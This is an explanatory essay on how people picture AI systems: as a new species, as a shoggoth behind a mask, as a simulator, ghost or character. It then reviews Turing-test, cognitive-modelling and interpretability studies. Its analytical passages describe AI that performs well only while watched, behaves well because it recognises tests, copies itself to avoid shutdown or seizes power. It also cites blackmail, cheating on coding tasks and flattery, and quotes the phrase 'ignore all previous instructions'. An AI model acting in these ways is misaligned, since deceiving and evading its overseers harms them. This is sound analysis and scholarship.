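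In the same talk, Suleyman predicted that AIs would be companions, confidants, friends and partners. People who want to contain a new species are probably thinking of something like an invasive weed or a virus, while people who look forward to living with one are thinking of something like a dog. Suleyman wanted both containment and companionship, so his audience could take the comparison either way. Near the end he dropped it, saying that AI is everything people have created, "distilled down", and in that sense "it isn't a new species at all".

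Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then pressed Suleyman on reproduction. Anderson said a digital species could copy itself in nine nanoseconds instead of nine months, so a disaster might take only an hour. Suleyman answered that there was no evidence for this, but conceded that it was "one of the weaknesses of the species framing". An AI could replicate itself only if engineers gave it that capability, he said, and he thought they should not. People expect every species to reproduce, so the word "species" implied a property that Suleyman did not want AI to have.

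By August 2025, Suleyman was worried about people who took the idea of AI as a new species too seriously. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he described systems that would show all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious, and said that developers could build one within two or three years. He feared that users would campaign for the rights of such systems, and that nobody would be able to prove the systems weren't conscious.

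That essay does not use the word "species", but it repeats most of his earlier reasons for using it. He lists what a seemingly conscious AI would need: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, a claim to have experiences, a sense of self, motivations that look like its own, planning and autonomy. At TED in 2024 he had cited language, memory, personality, planning and autonomy as evidence that AI was more than a tool. In 2025 he described them as part of what would create an illusion of consciousness. He still wanted AI companions, but with "personality without personhood", and he suggested that designers build in moments that break the illusion and remind users what they are talking to.

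Suleyman used the word again in September 2026, as a warning, when he said on the BBC's *Today* programme that careless development could produce a "silicon species" able to rival humans. According to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*, he meant that this could happen if companies let AI systems set their own objectives, earn money and own assets. He argued that such systems would compete with people for resources however much they claimed to value humanity. His main target was Anthropic, which he accused of encouraging its model Claude to seem human. Anthropic treats whether Claude is conscious as an open question.

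Six weeks later he used the metaphor in another sense. In a post that the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports, he denied that AI developers had any right to create "a new species of conscious beings". He said he would change his mind about today's systems if new evidence turned up, and would call on everyone to stop development if consciousness began to emerge in training. In September he had applied the metaphor to AI that owned property, and in November he applied it to AI that could feel. These are separate dangers, since bacteria compete for resources without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything, and a conscious machine with no money or objectives of its own might not compete with anyone.

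Suleyman also thinks that talking about what he fears could bring it about. He objects to Anthropic training Claude on a document that encourages it to explore the idea that it has feelings, and he expects models trained this way to start believing they deserve rights. If he is right about how this happens, writers who call AI a new species with interests of its own are adding to the text from which later models will learn how a new species behaves.

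### Does the word fit?

By the definition most people learn at school, which owes much to the biologist Ernst Mayr, a species is a group of populations whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. AI systems don't breed, so they don't meet this definition. Neither do bacteria, which multiply by dividing in two and pick up genes from distant relatives, but biologists still name bacterial species. It is more useful to ask which of the usual features of a species AI systems have.

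A gorilla inherits its genes from two gorilla parents, but a new language model may inherit none of its predecessor's weights, because its developer may start training from fresh random numbers. The developer still reuses the method and much of the training text, and applies what it learned from the last attempt. It may also train the new model on answers from a rival company's model. A family tree of such systems would therefore have many branches that cross and rejoin, and almost all of the systems would trace back to a very large amount of human writing.

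The closest AI equivalent of interbreeding is averaging models' weights, which is possible only between copies of one network. By that test, each developer's models would form one or more species of their own. "AI" would then be a broad category like "animal", and a forecast of what "the new species" will do would be too general to be of much use.

Models can be copied much faster than gorillas breed, but not in Anderson's nine nanoseconds, since light travels less than three metres in that time. Sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second would take 800 seconds, or about thirteen minutes. The copy then does nothing until somebody supplies the specialised computers to run it. At present people or their programs decide when that happens, as Butler said of the machines of 1863.

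It's also unclear what would count as an individual member of the species. A single set of weights may be holding a million conversations at once on thousands of machines. The company may sell it under several names, and may replace the network behind a name overnight, so that users notice only a slight change in their assistant. A census could count networks, running copies, conversations or products, and the totals would range from hundreds to hundreds of millions. This matters for forecasts, because "it will try to survive" means little until we know whether "it" is the weights, the conversation or the brand.

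Natural selection requires offspring that vary, so that some do better than others. Exact copies of an AI don't vary, so selection can't act on them, however many there are. The variation is between versions, which developers produce deliberately and test, keeping the ones that sell or score well. If copies began to alter themselves and spread without permission, natural selection would apply to them and favour those that spread best. That would be a reason to expect AI to become more like a wild species, and it depends on the capability that Suleyman wants engineers to leave out.

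Darwin thought the struggle for existence was usually fiercest between members of the same species, because they live in the same places and need the same food. People who speak of AI as a new species often assume nearly the opposite, that its members would take each other's side. Copies of a model have more in common than members of a species do, but being identical doesn't make them allies. Two copies may negotiate for a buyer and a seller, each trying to get a good price for its own client. Copies might cooperate closely if training gave them a shared goal, but they would do so because of the goal, not because they are identical.

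Animals feel hunger because they die if they don't eat. A model needs electricity to run, but losing power need not destroy it. Hinton pointed out in 2023 that people can run the system again on other hardware if its weights are stored somewhere, which he called a kind of immortality. If Karpathy is right, a model also has no inborn urge to meet its needs.

### Rivals and companions

Ecologists have a simple model of when two species get in each other's way. Let N₁ be the size of the first population, K₁ the largest number that its surroundings could support if it were alone, and r₁ its natural rate of growth. N₂ is the size of the second population, and α says how much of the first one's livelihood each member of the second uses up:

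growth of N₁ = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α × N₂) ÷ K₁)

The first species stops growing when N₁ = K₁ − α × N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, K₁ is the population the first species would reach alone, and α measures how much the two rely on the same resources. Suppose K₁ is 1,000 and there are 800 of the other species. If the two live on exactly the same things, α is 1 and the first population settles at 200. If they hardly overlap and α is 0.1, it settles at 920. Intelligence isn't in the formula, so a stupid species that eats the same food competes more strongly than a clever one that eats something else. But intelligence increases the overlap by letting a species find new uses for things, as people did with the gorillas' forest.

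People and AI systems already use the same electricity and land. But when a data centre pushes up the price of power in a town, a company has outbid the residents, and they can complain to the company or to the government. The conditions Suleyman listed in September 2026 would change this. A system with its own money and objectives could bid for itself, and it would then make sense to call AI a competing species, even if the system were neither hostile nor conscious. Bengio's machine without goals would not compete in this way, though its owners might still use it to compete with other people for resources.

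People who expect AI to be a companion usually have dogs in mind. Dogs descend from wolves, and they became what they are because, over thousands of years, people influenced which of them bred. Developers have more control over AI, since they decide which versions continue and can change a model's behaviour directly. They may use that control badly, for instance by selecting models that flatter their users, just as breeders have produced dogs that can barely breathe. But forecasts of a peaceful companion depend on people keeping that control, which they could not do with the self-copying probe that Page expected would explore the galaxies.

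## The mask, the character and the ghost: pictures of language models

Language models mostly don't look strange, as a demon, an alien fleet or a wild species would. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people talked to a program that answered like a polite, well-read person. Those who still wanted to call it alien usually said that the strangeness lay in whatever produced the answers, so people began to picture a language model as a friendly surface with something else behind it. They disagree about what is behind it, and therefore about whether an assistant that has been pleasant so far will stay pleasant.

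### The drawing and its parts

On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, TetraspaceWest, replied with a drawing that Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* lists as the earliest known picture of a language model as a shoggoth. It shows two nearly identical creatures with many tentacles and eyes. One is labelled "GPT-3". The other wears a small smiling mask and is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of post-training in which people compare a model's answers and the training program adjusts the network to give more of the kind they preferred.

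*Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci's study of how the shoggoth comparison spread, found that it was once about looks. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, a program that turned photographs of clouds and kittens into melted animals with too many eyes, and a Reddit user who saw one of the pictures asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. The user was describing a picture made by a network, while the 2022 drawing shows the network itself as the monster.

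The name comes from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931, in which a civilisation from space settles in Antarctica and breeds shoggoths as slaves. Shoggoths have no fixed shape and can grow whatever organs a task requires, and in time they develop minds of their own and rebel. Their shapelessness suits a base model, which can write as a nurse or as a murderer, and their servitude suits an assistant. The comparison also suggests that AI will rebel, much as Musk's demon suggested that it would escape, but the drawing gives no evidence for this.

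The creature stands for the base model and the mask for its training as an assistant. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* describes a popular version from February 2023 that puts a small human face between them. There the creature is pre-training, the face is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, and the smile, now on a stick, is RLHF. The relative sizes imply that assistant training alters only the surface of the network. Researchers can investigate whether that is true, but the drawing is not evidence for it. The post that introduced the image also described GPT-3 as a mirror. If that is right, people who recoil from the monster are recoiling from a reflection of human writing.

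Kevin Roose introduced the shoggoth to readers of the *New York Times* in May 2023. After his conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, a friend in the industry had congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi tell this story in an *Economist* essay quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*. But if Sydney was following a familiar plot, Roose saw another mask rather than the creature behind it.

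In March 2023 a user of the LessWrong forum asked why anybody assumed there was a real shoggoth, when the model might be just a pile of masks. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. As Lambert retells the exchange, Gwern added that people often get a model to break its rules by swapping one persona for another. Both could be right, because something certainly computes the words, but it could do so without wanting anything. Farrell and Shalizi group language models with older systems such as markets, and a market works out the price of bread from what millions of people know without wanting anything.

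### An alien that performs

The account closest to the drawing treats the network as an agent that plays the friendly assistant for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues describe this view without adopting it. They compare the network to a man playing Hamlet who could, if he wanted, have the prince call for higher pay for actors. An audience that knew everything about Hamlet might still not predict this, because the actor makes the decision. In the same way, someone who understood an AI assistant's personality perfectly could be wrong about what the system would do. Unlike a human actor, though, the network on this account may have aims that no person would have or recognise.

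Colin Fraser, whom Willison (2025) quotes, gave a milder version. He wrote that Claude is a character in stories that the network writes, and that a user who chats with Claude writes half of the transcript while "the Shoggoth" writes the other half. He said that Claude is fake and the shoggoth is real, with motives that are "almost impossible to understand". Yet he then stated the motive in one sentence, saying that the shoggoth wants to produce text likely to please the people who rate it. An agent with that aim would be strange but fairly easy to predict. One would expect flattery, confident answers to questions it can't answer, and better work where the raters can check it.

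### A simulator with no aims of its own

A pseudonymous writer called janus had proposed a different picture in *Simulators*, three months before the drawing. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* that writers on AI safety in the 2010s had expected three kinds of machine. An agent pursues a goal, such as stopping global warming, without further instructions. A genie carries out one order and waits for the next, and an oracle only answers questions. Janus argued that GPT is none of these. It can continue a text about somebody who pursues goals, or about a falling rock, and has no stake in either. The laws of physics similarly govern a burglar's movements without having his goals.

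Janus called the network a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. The relation between them is easier to see in a formula. Suppose that the text so far could have come from several kinds of author. The network's probability for the next word is then roughly

P(next word) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next word | author, text so far)

with one term in the sum for each kind of author. Nobody programs this sum, and a real network may only approximate it. But it accounts for a story that Alexander retells, in which a user asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a good one. Imagine that an expert would answer correctly 95% of the time and a careless forum poster 30%. If the question reads like something from a forum, so that the probability of an expert author is only 20%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.2 × 0.95 +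 0.8 × 0.30, or 43%. If the new wording raises the probability of an expert to 90%, the chance becomes about 89%. The network knows exactly as much as before, and only the supposed author has changed.

In "Role play with large language models", published in *Nature* in 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds considered a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model may not have settled on an object, and if the user asks it to generate the final answer again, it may name a different one that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, at each point in a conversation, many characters could have said what the assistant has said so far, and the next words narrow them down. They warned that a model merely playing a character who is afraid of being switched off can still act as that character would.

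### A character that explains nearly everything

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model starts from the same picture of pre-training. They think post-training then picks out one character, which they call the Assistant, and fills in its personality, and that this character's traits largely determine how the system behaves. They don't claim the idea is original, and they name janus and Shanahan among their forerunners.

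Their way of predicting what training will do is to ask what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular question. Suppose that, at the start, a network treats the Assistant as a careful adviser with probability 90% and a malicious prankster with probability 10%. The adviser gives wrong medical advice 2% of the time and the prankster 60%. If the developers then train the network on a wrong medical answer, the probability of the prankster becomes

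(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 77%

A prankster would give bad answers on other subjects besides medicine, so the model should get worse on those too. But if the user had asked for a wrong answer to use in a quiz, the adviser and the prankster would both supply one, so training on it would hardly change the probability of either character. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act, whereas a child praised for real bullying learns to bully. They think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates probabilities in this way.

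The same reasoning suggests that training a model to tell even a small lie could do harm. If developers want a model to keep its instructions secret, they could train it to say that it has none, or that it can't discuss them. Both answers protect the secret, but only a character willing to lie would deny having instructions, so training the model to do that might make it more willing to lie in general.

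They give two reasons for thinking that the character accounts for most of the system's behaviour. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the base model already had, which would leave little room for a new agent to form. Second, training tends to reuse what is there. Bats, whales and people have versions of the same forelimb bones because evolution adapted an existing limb. Similarly, adjusting a character the network can already simulate looks easier than building a separate source of goals beside it.

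Neither reason is conclusive. Networks that start from random numbers have learned to play Go at superhuman level without seeing any human games, so training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal with no character involved. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training would leave more room for this. Jobs for which human writing offers no model, such as reading raw data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once, might do the same. Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains today, and *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the effect of any method of making models safer depends on the answer.

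One of their examples shows how a system could mislead people even though none of its characters lies. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice isn't the one answering. An investigator who examined both characters for deceit would find none, because the deception is in the switching. Marks and colleagues call this the router view, on which the switching mechanism may pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged, that none of the characters shares. They expect such a mechanism to be crude,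 with a goal that one could guess from the training.

### What each account forecasts

Suppose a company puts an AI assistant in charge of a warehouse, and a storm cuts it off from its human supervisors for a month. The assistant has always been conscientious, and nothing like this happened in its training.

If an alien is performing the part, its good record is weak evidence of how it will behave alone, because performing well may have been in its interest while people were watching. Its behaviour during a month alone would depend on whether that month offered something it wanted. Nobody knows its aims, so the only guide is Bostrom's list of means that are useful for many different aims, which suggests it might copy itself elsewhere or make itself hard to switch off.

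If the network only simulates, what it writes next depends on both the assistant's record and the kind of text the situation resembles. Stock reports lead to more stock reports. But if the unanswered messages begin to read like the opening of a film about an abandoned machine, the network may continue the film, and a small change in wording could decide which happens. The assistant need not have planned anything. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story like *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out decent and becomes corrupt without intending to.

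If the character explains nearly everything, one can predict the model's behaviour as one would that of a reliable warehouse manager, who would keep ordering stock, write down decisions for the supervisors to review and refuse to sell the forklifts. The model would still make mistakes that no manager would make. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the network, just as a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist thinks so. Any serious misconduct should have familiar causes, and they mention ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. Misconduct with these causes would be less surprising, but it could still be dangerous.

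The accounts agree about ordinary conversations and differ about rare events, so how well daily use of chatbots can distinguish them depends on how often the alien would drop its mask. Suppose it would do so in one conversation in 10,000, a sincere assistant never would, and we begin by thinking the two equally likely. After 10,000 normal conversations, the probability of the alien has fallen to about 27%. After 100,000, it is about one in 22,000. But if the alien would drop its mask only when it could get away with it, normal conversations are as likely with the alien as without it, and the probability stays at one half however many we observe.

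Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to theories like this, which no evidence could disprove. They run a company called Mechanize, and they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They write that someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The example is fair, but we dismiss the poisoning theory because we know a lot about office workers, nearly all of whom are harmless, and we have no comparable record of minds made by training. What we should believe about a model before seeing any of its conversations depends on what training is likely to produce, which is a dispute about what models inherit.

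### An actress among drunks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case against inheritance in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict everything each regular in a bar will say when drunk. She has to know them as individuals, because a language model has to predict particular people and not an average one. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse Alice with Carol, and anyone adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would reverse the change. Similarly, someone who becomes very good at imitating birds doesn't turn into a bird.

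1. Pre-training adjusts a network to predict what many different people will write.
2. One can predict people in a certain state without being in that state, and being in it may make the predictions worse.
3. So pre-training doesn't in itself give a network the feelings or motives of the people it predicts.
4. Later training rewards the network for producing the words that people want, which again rewards the performance and not the motive.
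5. So kind words from an assistant are not evidence of kindness in whatever produces them.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people often predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves. They say this works because all human brains share a basic structure, so each of us can use our own as a model of somebody else's. They argue that a network can't do this because it starts out with nothing in common with the people it has to predict. They imagine a company training an AI only on kind things that people have said, and admit that it might make them cry, but write that "it wouldn't be real", any more than a play is real after the curtain falls.

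Premise 2 is appealing partly because its example is drunkenness, which interferes with nearly everything, including prediction. Other states don't. Marks and colleagues point out that a network has to be able to multiply to predict the next line of a worked multiplication. Similarly, an actress who could predict what a mathematician would say about problems new to them both would be a mathematician herself. So the question is whether a network can predict motivated behavior without having the motives, as with drunkenness, or has to have them, as it has to be able to multiply.

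A language model playing a generous character doesn't seem to be quite like either a generous person or a con man. A con man can predict what a generous person would do without being generous, but he has plans of his own and uses the prediction to serve them. If a system predicts what a generous character would do and then does it, in every situation, the prediction has the same role in its behaviour that a motive has in ours. Whether anything in the system feels generous might matter a great deal morally, but it wouldn't change a forecast of what the system will do.

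Yudkowsky and Soares compare the network to an actress. We know that an actress is performing because we know that she has another life with wants of her own, so their comparison assumes that the network has something similar. Their argument, if it works, shows that the machinery behind the words isn't much like a person, but not that it has aims. A simulator with no aims would satisfy every premise. Marks and colleagues distinguish a faithful actor, who keeps his own wishes out of the part, from an unfaithful one. Only the unfaithful actor is dangerous, and only if the play ends at some point, which for a model in use could only mean a situation so unlike its training that the performance breaks down.

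### Whether human text shapes the motives

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a language model has to learn early what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm, because it can't predict human writing without these ideas. Developers begin to shape its conduct only afterwards, so its motives can be built from ideas it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favored ancestors who left descendants but gave us a liking for sugar and sex instead. Carlsmith replies that natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about their genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. He grants that a machine might know what honesty is and not care about it, and claims only that a motive is more likely to take a certain shape if the concept for it already exists.

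Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison between training and evolution, but for a different reason. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. We can predict quite reliably that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending at interest as wrong will think so too. This suggests that training can instil a moral view, although many people have secretly done things they were brought up to disapprove of.

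Barnett and colleagues also go through the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list as signs of alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that cheated on coding tasks, one that flattered its users, and the chatbot Grok, which made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". They call all of this "distinctly human", since Hitler was a person. That is hard to deny as a description of the behaviour, but Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a performer with alien reasons would still use human material, because it has no other. The list is weak evidence for either side unless somebody can say what an alien misdeed would look like.

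Their further claim, that human-like AIs would be safe enough, is weaker. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. One reader commented on the article that a single superintelligent human could also cause disaster out of ordinary selfishness. On that view, the dispute about alien motives is a distraction, because an AI that inherited human motives might still be dangerous in familiar ways.

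*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that a machine that accurately imitates humans would very likely neither gain total control over humanity nor let everyone die, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would let everyone die if they did. This conclusion depends heavily on the imitation being accurate, and a system that developers have also rewarded for completing tasks is no longer a pure imitator. People have also failed to gain total control at least partly because they lacked the means, so the historical record is a poor guide to what an imitation of a person would do if it could run as a million copies.

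### How human-like must a safe AI be?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alien motives are enough for catastrophe. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, current methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives, the world such an AI would most want is worthless to us, and a superintelligent one could bring that world about. Carlsmith suspects the first step is partly right. The reasoning some models write out before answering strikes him as creepy, and he thinks their motives might well turn out to be strange if we understood them. He was about to join Anthropic when he published the essay, and said he was speaking only for himself.

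His main objection is that the argument treats an AI's motives as if they had to be exactly right. He accepts that they would have to be if we meant to hand the world to a machine and let it pursue its favourite future without correction. But he wants something more modest, an AI that follows instructions and turns down any chance to seize power. That depends less on which future the AI would like best than on which actions it refuses to take, and he thinks those refusals don't need to be as exact as its ambitions would.

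Carlsmith explains this with pictures of cats. Software that recognises cats does it differently from people, and specially altered pictures that would fool nobody can fool the software, but it is still reliable enough for most purposes. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of which show cats, and accepts all the cats plus ten other pictures by mistake. If the task is to pick any cat, and the program chooses at random from the pictures it accepted, it goes wrong about 1% of the time. If the task is to find the most catlike picture, and one of the ten mistakes scores higher than every real cat, it goes wrong every time. Searching for the highest score picks out cases where the program's standard for a cat differs from ours. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to do wrong is like picking any cat, while remaking the world to suit one's values is like looking for the most catlike picture.

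Carlsmith makes the same point with a moral example. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout its training. The second AI won't necessarily lie when it matters. Two people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't conclude that one of them will cheat us in the first unusual situation. But the difference does make the second AI harder to predict, as Carlsmith says. When a machine applies a concept that isn't quite ours, we have to rely on tests, and some situations can't be tested safely in advance.

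Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that can't be fully satisfied, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that an AI with a reason to seize power may have stronger reasons not to. It may be averse to the methods it would have to use, or afraid of failing, and people can also limit its opportunities. He thinks the book describes an AI so powerful that taking over would have almost no downside for it, so even a very weak desire would be reason enough. He doubts that the AIs that come before a superintelligence will be like this, and he hopes those earlier AIs will help with the later problems.

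He acknowledges that things could still go wrong. An AI told to make money over ten years without breaking the law has a constant reason to look for legal loopholes. If its scruples are too weak, it will override them when the gain is large, and if they are too strong, it may be so afraid of breaking a rule that it becomes useless. An AI might also behave well in tests because it has worked out that they are tests. These difficulties would arise with human motives as well as alien ones.

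Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI count each episode like Sydney as evidence that making AI safe is hard, but don't count the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it's easy. He is partly right, because uneventful conversations are evidence against an alien behind the mask that would sometimes slip, though not against one that waits for its chance. He agrees that an AI of the second kind is possible. Despite his objections to the book, he calls relying on strange drives in machines cleverer than we are "extremely scary" and wants researchers to look for a way to avoid it.

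### Ghosts

In October 2025, Karpathy offered a picture that falls between the alien and the human character. He wrote that researchers who build language models are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. A ghost, in his sense, is an imperfect replica, distilled from documents people have written and then adjusted by further training. It is human in origin and in much of what it knows, but it lacks a body and an animal's inborn drives. He suggested that ghosts might be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds.

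Karpathy's picture gives inheritance a limited role. The ghost inherits our knowledge and our ways of talking, so an observer can expect it to respond to an insult or a joke much as people do in print. Its abilities are as uneven as its training, so in the cut-off warehouse one would expect it to work competently with sudden lapses, and probably not to plot. The word "ghost" is less helpful, since the ghosts in most stories come back because they want something. Karpathy's ghosts have no goals unless training gives them some, and his picture doesn't settle the argument between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky over whether training does so.

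Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, asked in a 2025 paper on AI consciousness whether there might be experience behind the characters, quite unlike what they describe. He considered a "shoggoth hypothesis", on which a single conscious subject lies behind all the roles a model plays. He also considered a "flicker hypothesis", on which there are only brief, disconnected moments of experience as the network computes each piece of text. He presented both as possibilities, not as his beliefs. Asking the assistant wouldn't settle the matter, because its way of talking about feelings comes from human writing, and it would describe a human inner life whether the network had an alien one or none at all.

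## Experiments on how human-like language models are

Asking an assistant how human it is won't settle the question, so researchers have compared the behavior of language models with that of people, traced how networks reach their answers, and retrained models slightly to see what happens to their character. Each approach concerns a different way a mind can be unlike ours.

### Passing for a person

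In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if someone exchanging typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that two language models had passed. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment and a newer model.

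In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person on one side of a split screen and a program on the other. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which was the person. The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 psychology students at their university, UC San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

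An interrogator who guessed would pick the program as the human half the time. The interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real people it was up against. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The low figure for ELIZA shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

But GPT-4.5 and LLaMa got these scores after Jones and Bergen had told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the instructions left out this persona and told the models only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, along with some recent news and facts about the game, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38%. Among the students, both scored below 30%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model tested only with the short instructions,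 scored 21%, slightly worse than ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result. They argue that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that a person wrote ELIZA's script too. Developers could also train a model to adopt the same manner without being asked. They accept that models can't easily work out for themselves what will seem human. Bergen made the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, distinguishing the ability to appear human from the ability to work out how.

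The researchers didn't give the human witnesses a persona, and they concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They then ran new games, so the choice doesn't inflate the 73%, but the figure describes a model at its most convincing.

The interrogators mostly made small talk, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Asking about human experiences was one of their least effective strategies, perhaps because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They did best when they typed nonsense or a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried this, and those who did may just have been better at the game. Still, the result suggests that models resemble people least where they have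 the least human writing to imitate.

Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude and they thought an AI would not be. The test therefore measures both how well a program matches people's idea of a human and how well it avoids their idea of an AI. A model that answers like a courteous assistant matches their idea of an AI, even if it writes well.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 89 of 150 games, or 59%. That is a little over two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers call it marginal. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. People who used chatbots often, or said they knew a lot about them, were no better at spotting one.

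These results support the part of Hinton's remark about speaking very good English. They can't support the part about being aliens, because a thoroughly human program and one that was only imitating a human could both have produced them.

### Predicting people's choices

A model can also imitate people by making the choices they would make in an experiment. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical task, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees what it pays. The model reads the record so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

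The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. They scored it with the same kind of penalty used to train language models, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged about 0.44, against 0.58 for the unmodified Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The penalty uses natural logarithms, so Centaur typically gave a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%, to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

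Llama did almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for the purpose, even though it had learned from text without this training. Some of the experiments may have been in its training text, but the more likely reason is that people write a great deal about how they make choices.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Binz's team considers Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and takes its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it resembles the mechanisms behind that behaviour. The team also reported that Centaur's internal activity became more similar to human data during training.

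*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error. Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people decide, so its critics see it as on the way to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They add that it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data no human produced. If so, a good fit to human choices can't be evidence of a human-like mechanism.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for ways in which Centaur differs from people. He and his colleagues found that it could repeat 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. This is a serious problem if Centaur is meant as a theory of human cognition, because the limits of memory explain many of the mistakes people make. It matters less if Centaur is only used to predict choices, such as which slot machine a person will pick.

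Centaur's success also doesn't show what the model itself would choose. A system that can predict what people will do and can also remember 256 digits is rather like Yudkowsky and Soares's actress, who learns to imitate the drunks in a bar without getting drunk herself.

### Adding two numbers

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and produced a 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, it must be 95.

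When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add, but the model had used a different method. Its explanation came from text in which people explain addition, while its method developed as training adjusted the network to get the digits right, and nothing required the two to match.

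People are sometimes wrong about themselves in a similar way. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the model's mistake with "choice blindness". In the experiments that gave the effect its name, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of them then explained why they had preferred it. However, people who carry the one on paper can usually report that they did. The model seems unusual in being wrong about a procedure that people carry out deliberately.

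The tracing method has limits. It replaces part of the real network with a simpler one to make the steps readable, and the Anthropic team said it gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did test their account of addition, though, by interfering with the paths and checking whether the answer changed as expected.

### Do different networks end up alike?

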